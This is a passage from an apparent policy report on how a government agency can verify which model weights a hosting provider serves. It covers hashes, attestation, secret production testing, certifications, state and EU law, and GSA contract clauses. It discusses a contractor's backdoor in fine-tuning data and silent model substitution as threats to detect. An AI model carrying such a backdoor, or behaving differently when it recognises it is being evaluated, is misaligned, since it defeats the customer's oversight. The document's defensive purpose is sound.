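| Re-testing after each change | Measuring the effect of a change the provider knows about | Accidental changes, and effects outside the test |
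| Evaluator access to production | Finding differences that nobody planned or reported | Rare faults, and changes on subjects the evaluator doesn't ask about |

With version pinning, the customer requests a specific dated version instead of whatever the provider currently offers under a general name. This makes comparisons much easier, but the customer must still trust that the version's name always refers to the same weights. Pinning wouldn't have prevented the 2025 serving faults, which affected requests to the right model. A hash in the contract, together with attestation, would be a stronger form of pinning for the weights.

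Re-testing depends on someone recognizing that a change matters. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Its earlier tests did not detect the harm from the line about shorter answers, so choosing the right tests matters as much as promising to run them. A full evaluation after every change could be expensive, so a provider might reasonably repeat only the relevant parts.

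Evaluators with access to production can catch problems the provider missed. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems. An outside evaluator can do something similar, without reading anyone's conversations, by sending questions through a customer account that the provider can't recognize as the evaluator's.

The evaluator should spread its questions over many separate sessions. In the 2025 routing fault, if a user's request went to the wrong server, follow-up questions were likely to go there too. If 5 percent of sessions start on a faulty server, one long session has a 5 percent chance of revealing the fault, however many questions it contains. With sixty short sessions, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one starts on a faulty server.

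For the benefits service, the agency could pin the 8-bit file by its hash and ask for a new evaluation whenever any of the six parts of the configuration changes. The evaluator could also send a small, secret set of questions to the production system every week. If the provider also let the evaluator see the current system prompt and filter versions, the evaluator would have a much better chance of explaining why a score had changed.

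## What other certificates, laws and contracts require

The agency could ask the hosting provider for pinned hashes, attestation and weekly tests, but the provider can refuse unless a rule or contract requires them. Several certificates and laws require companies to protect weights from theft or tampering. Hardly any require a provider to prove to a customer which weights are running, so the agency will probably have to add that requirement to its contract.

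### What common certificates cover

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's assessment of a service provider's controls. It always covers security, and the provider can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type II report, the firm also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. The provider largely decides which systems to include, so a report could cover the customer database but not the servers that load the weights.

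ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages AI. A certified company has, for example, a process for recording where its data came from, but the certificate doesn't show what the company recorded for a particular model. Zhou and colleagues conclude that, for nearly all the security goals they studied, the standard applies only at the level of the management system.

The US Defense Department gives cloud services an impact level, from 2 for public information to 6 for information classified up to Secret. The levels build on FedRAMP's requirements. An impact level indicates what data may go into a service, but it doesn't identify the model the service runs.

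The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from an industry group, are much more specific about weights. Four of the controls matter most here:

- MDS-08 has companies recompute the hashes of their checkpoints at least once a year, and whenever a model changes hands.
- MDS-09 has them sign models and verify the signature whenever a model changes hands or someone loads it from storage.
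- MDS-02 has them scan model files for vulnerabilities and attacks at each handover.
- MDS-05 has them check that a model's documentation matches the current model.

If the hosting provider followed MDS-09, a swapped file would fail the check when a server loaded it. If it followed only MDS-08, the swap could go undetected for a year. Auditors also look for a secure way of sending hashes to companies further down the supply chain, which would give the hosting provider hashes to check its files against.

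The guidelines are for auditing companies that develop, train and distribute models, such as the fine-tuning company. The agency should therefore ask whether the hosting provider's own audit covered the same controls. It can also ask whether the scope of SOC 2 and ISO reports includes the training environment, the data pipelines and the deployment infrastructure, a question the Cloud Security Alliance gives auditors.

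| Document | Tampering | Origin of training data | Served identity | Match with the evaluated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | General access and change controls, for the systems in scope | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management processes | A process for recording it | Not required | A process for testing models, but no proof for a given release |
| Defense impact level | General integrity controls, as in FedRAMP | No specific check | Not required | Not required |
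| Cloud Security Alliance controls | Hashes and signatures for model files | Dataset versions and documentation | Model version in the company's own logs | Documentation must match the current model |

In August 2025, NIST proposed a set of overlays that would adapt the controls in its SP 800-53 catalogue to AI systems, including one overlay for AI developers. An overlay selects and adjusts controls for a particular kind of system, so these could mention model weights explicitly, unlike FedRAMP's indicators. Agencies and assessors would still have to adopt them.

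### A gap in seven groups of frameworks

Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of frameworks and regulations with their six security goals. One of these goals is service integrity. Where the frameworks come near it, they mostly deal with harmful components that reach the provider from its suppliers:

- The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks and the Cloud Security Alliance's threat taxonomy cover malicious or compromised parts of the supply chain.
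- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its profile for generative AI cover third-party components.
- The EU AI Act covers poisoned pretrained components in high-risk systems.
- ISO/IEC 42001 deals with the subject through general management processes.
- China's interim measures and national standard for generative AI set requirements for the security of training data and models.

Zhou and colleagues found that none of these frameworks requires a provider to let customers check which model answered or whether the billed token count is right. The frameworks mostly treat the provider as the party that needs protection. That helps the agency when an outsider attacks the provider, but not when the provider itself substitutes a cheaper model.

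The comparison included the Cloud Security Alliance's threat taxonomy and a guide to testing AI agents, but not the controls for model providers described above. Those controls are stronger, but the company keeps the hashes and logs, so a customer still has to ask for them.

### State and European laws

Illinois's governor signed the state's AI Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law firm says the act is modelled largely on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and adds annual independent audits. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and the main safety duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

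The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning. The benefits model falls far below that. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. If the base model trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³

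or about 140 times less than the threshold.

Developers with annual revenue over $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework for models above the threshold. The framework must describe how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The Act doesn't define "unreleased". The sensible reading includes a model that customers can use online but can't download, since the developer has never released its weights. A developer could argue that the word covers only models it hasn't launched yet.

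Tampering with weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer then has 72 hours to report it to the state, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Even if the benefits model were large enough to qualify, its developer would probably not have to report an intruder who made it give wrong appeal deadlines.

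The Act requires an auditor who has no financial interest in the developer and has access to all the materials it reasonably needs. The developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the auditor checks compliance with the Act, which mostly means checking whether the developer follows its own framework. If the framework doesn't mention hashes, the auditor has little reason to ask for them.

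Developers must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. This connects evaluation to deployment only loosely, because the developer's own framework determines which modifications are substantial and the report doesn't have to include a hash.

Zhou and colleagues identify two articles of the EU AI Act that bear on security. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist data and model poisoning, and Article 55 requires cybersecurity protection for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes slightly closer to what the agency needs. Its model documentation form has a field for evidence of authenticity, such as a hash for a downloadable model or a web address for a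 hosted one, though the address identifies only the service and not the weights behind it.

| Law or code | Duty to protect weights | Duty to show a customer what is running |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's Act | Large developers must secure unreleased weights, from 2028 | None |
| California's SB 53 | Similar, and already in force | None |
| EU AI Act | Security duties for high-risk systems and for models with systemic risk | None |
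| EU code of practice | Protection against theft, for models with systemic risk | None, though the documentation may include a hash |

### Federal buying rules

Federal agencies also have to follow memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) reviews the main ones. M-25-21 keeps the requirement that agencies publish each year how they use AI. M-25-22, from April 2025, sets minimum requirements for buying AI and calls for independent evaluation. M-26-04, from December 2025, is specific to language models and requires vendors to supply documents such as a model card.

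Hickok objects that M-26-04 doesn't require vendors to disclose where their training data came from or which third-party components their models include, and that it lets vendors evaluate themselves. Agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok's organization has long lobbied OMB for stricter rules, but the omissions matter for the benefits model. The company that fine-tuned it could satisfy the memo with a model card that doesn't mention the contractor who supplied some of the training examples.

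In the defence authorization act for 2026, Congress separately required the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as tampering, data poisoning and theft. Like the state laws, this requirement mainly concerns protecting systems.

The General Services Administration's AI contract clause is more useful to a customer. GSA issued it around 1 October 2026 as a deviation from its acquisition regulation, which allows contracting officers to use it before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Its effective date is 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

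The first public draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) came in the aftermath of the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). The draft would have let agencies use a contractor's AI for any lawful government purpose. It would also have barred the AI from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies, but it would not have required the vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights.

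GSA published a heavily revised draft in June. According to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, a contractor would have to:

- give 30 days' written notice before adding, replacing or materially changing a language model
- give notice within seven days of identifying a change that weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful
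- report emergency changes immediately, and describe how to reverse them
- let the government test the model with its own benchmarks, which it can keep secret
- show that the companies in its supply chain comply, either by putting the requirements in their contracts or by collecting signed statements from them.

The draft calls those statements "attestations", but they are written promises that don't involve secure hardware. GSA changed the clause again before issuing it. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* covers the version now in use, and agencies should check each of these terms against that version.

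For the benefits service, 30 days' notice would be a big improvement on FedRAMP's rule, which lets a provider report a new model up to ten business days after adding it. The agency could have the new version evaluated before any employee used it. A provider might still argue that converting the model from 16 to 8 bits isn't a material change.

The March draft also came close to requiring served identity. A system that used intermediate steps would have had to summarize them for the government, including "model routing decisions with accompanying rationale". An agency would then have learned when the provider sent a question to a different model, if the provider reported honestly.

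GSA seems aware of the problem of silent changes. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the questions GSA put to the public in June, including whether the draft clause dealt adequately with foreign-controlled models that could change covertly and affect the government's data or decisions. Under the same draft, contractors would not have to disclose model weights, source code or trade secrets.

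### Contractors' objections to the clause

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argue that the June draft assumes a contractor owns and runs the model. Most contractors only integrate or use a model from another company, and they can't force that company to change its standard terms or reveal how it configured the model. The coalition wanted a safe harbour for contractors whose model provider refuses to cooperate.

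The coalition represents companies that sell to the government, so it has an interest in lighter duties, but the objection is fair. If the agency bought the benefits service through a reseller, the reseller couldn't produce a hash that the hosting provider refused to share. However, a safe harbour would leave the agency without the evidence and give the reseller less reason to look for a more cooperative provider.

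Another trade group, PSC (2026), called the supply-chain duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models and asked for a phased timeline. The developer of the benefits model's base model, for instance, published its weights for anyone to download and has no contract with the fine-tuning company or the agency. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that some earlier critics were relieved by the final clause but still worried about how it would work in practice.

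### Proposals for stronger rules

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They set out four options for AI and compared the security each would provide with the burden it would place on industry.

| Option | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
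|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory federal standards, with inspections and penalties | High | High | High |
| An extension of FedRAMP that authorizes AI developers for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The FedRAMP extension suits the agency best, because it would examine the developer as well as the cloud service. It would apply only to companies that choose to sell to the government, and Mitch and colleagues warn that very strict requirements could drive them away. All four options aim mainly to stop theft, misuse and compromise, so a developer could meet a high security standard and still give customers no way to check which model answered them.

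Banerjee and Aarne recommend voluntary NIST security frameworks covering the whole life of an AI system, a centre where AI companies and security agencies can share threat intelligence, and government research programmes on detecting subverted models. These would help companies that already want to protect their weights.

Zhou and colleagues come closer to the customer's problem by calling for logs that record which model, configuration and policy produced each answer, and that providers can disclose to customers and regulators without exposing private data. If secure hardware signed the entries, nobody would have to trust the log blindly, but this remains a research proposal.

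### Specimen contract terms

Until the rules change, the agency can ask for its own terms. The following wording would suit the benefits service, and a lawyer would need to adapt it:

1. **Named hashes.** "The Provider shall serve only the model files whose SHA-256 hashes appear in Schedule A. It shall tell the Agency within 72 hours of discovering that any server has used other files."
2. **Notice of changes.** "The Provider shall give 30 days' notice before changing a file in Schedule A, and shall supply the new hashes and a signed conversion record. It may make an urgent security fix at once if it gives notice the same day."
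3. **Attestation.** "Each server that answers the Agency shall supply a hardware-signed report covering the hashes in Schedule A at the start of each session. The Agency may treat a missing report as a failed one."
4. **Audit rights.** "The Agency's evaluator may test the production service at any time through ordinary accounts, without disclosing its questions. Once a year, it may inspect the Provider's records of which files its servers loaded."
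5. **Training records.** "The fine-tuning company shall keep its training data and a list of everyone who supplied it until the contract ends, and shall let the evaluator examine both."

Schedule A should include the tokenizer, configuration and chat template as well as the weights. The fifth term belongs in the contract with the fine-tuning company, or in a subcontract. Only that term would help anyone find the contractor's backdoor, because the backdoor is already in the files that Schedule A lists.

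| Term | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Named hashes | Staff time to keep the schedule current, since the computing costs almost nothing |
| Notice of changes | Slower updates, and about 8 gigabytes of extra GPU memory wherever the old and new 8-bit versions run side by side |
| Attestation | Suitable hardware, engineering work and roughly 1 to 7 percent of the model's speed on a well-configured system, but up to 40 percent on a badly configured one |
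| Audit rights | Mostly the evaluator's time, because a statistical test of one endpoint cost less than a dollar in 2024 |
| Training records | Storage, which is cheap for a small fine-tuning dataset, and care with any personal information in it |

Providers will probably object that some of these terms expose trade secrets. The objection is weak for hashes, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from a hash. A hash can still reveal that two products use the same file, or that an expensive service runs an unmodified public model. The agency could agree to keep the schedule confidential. If a provider still refused, the agency would have good reason to consider other providers.

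The objection is stronger for attestation. Someone has to read the serving software, which may contain valuable engineering, to confirm that it loads only the listed weights. The provider could show the code to an independent reviewer, who would publish only the measurement of the approved version. The agency would have to trust the reviewer but wouldn't need to see the code.

Notice periods conflict with frequent updates. Under a 30-day rule, a provider that updates its model every week would always have about four versions waiting, and the agency would miss a month of improvements, including safety fixes. FedRAMP stopped requiring prior approval of changes for much the same reason.

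GSA's March draft had a better arrangement for services that update their models often. It asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new models together for 30 days before retiring the old one, or 15 days for a minor version. The agency could accept notice and the new hashes on the day of release if the agency could keep using the old version while its evaluator tested the new one. The provider could then update its other customers immediately.

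A large AI company is unlikely to rewrite its standard contract for one small agency. The hosting provider in the benefits example has more reason to agree, because it runs a custom model for a particular customer. The agency should write down why it needs these terms, since FedRAMP's draft rules allow an agency to add security requirements only where it can show a need. If it can't get all five terms, it should start with the hashes and the right to test, because they require little from the provider and are hard to justify refusing.
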